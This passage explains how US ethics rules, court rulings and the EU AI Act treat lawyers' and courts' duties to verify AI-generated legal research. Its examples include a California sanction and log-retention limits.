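American rules put the duty to check on the lawyer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the main national guidance, although each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts need not reread every contract that it summarises. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the analysis and the citations, and correct any failure to include controlling authority. Following the links in an answer cannot meet that last requirement, because the answer does not link to cases it omits.

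Courts have also expected lawyers to do the checking themselves. In a California case, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a lawyer added AI-generated quotations to a brief and asked a paralegal to verify them, but the paralegal thought the lawyer had already done so. According to the ruling, reprinted in Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026), the plan would have been inadequate even without the misunderstanding, because State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review the output. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $1,500. The judges in *Farris* likewise faulted the lawyer for relying on "staff". An office estimating the cost of checking therefore has to use a lawyer's hourly rate, and it would be risky to assume that an automatic checker could replace the lawyer.

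UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026, requiring filings in the state to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as their users. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a court research and interpret the law or apply it to facts. A law firm's own research tool is not on that list, so the same knowledge graph could be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does. Even a court's tool may not count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

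Under the Act's original text, the duties for these systems apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses on this list until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

Where the duties apply, people affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not explicitly require the explanation to show whether the system's output depended on the law it cited. A court could probably comply by describing how it used the tool and giving sound legal reasons.

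Providers and users must generally keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a legal dispute. The Act does not apply to the English prosecutor, but her case illustrates the risk. She made her decision on April 21, and the High Court heard the challenge on October 20. Under a six-month rule, her office could have deleted the log of her search the day after the hearing.
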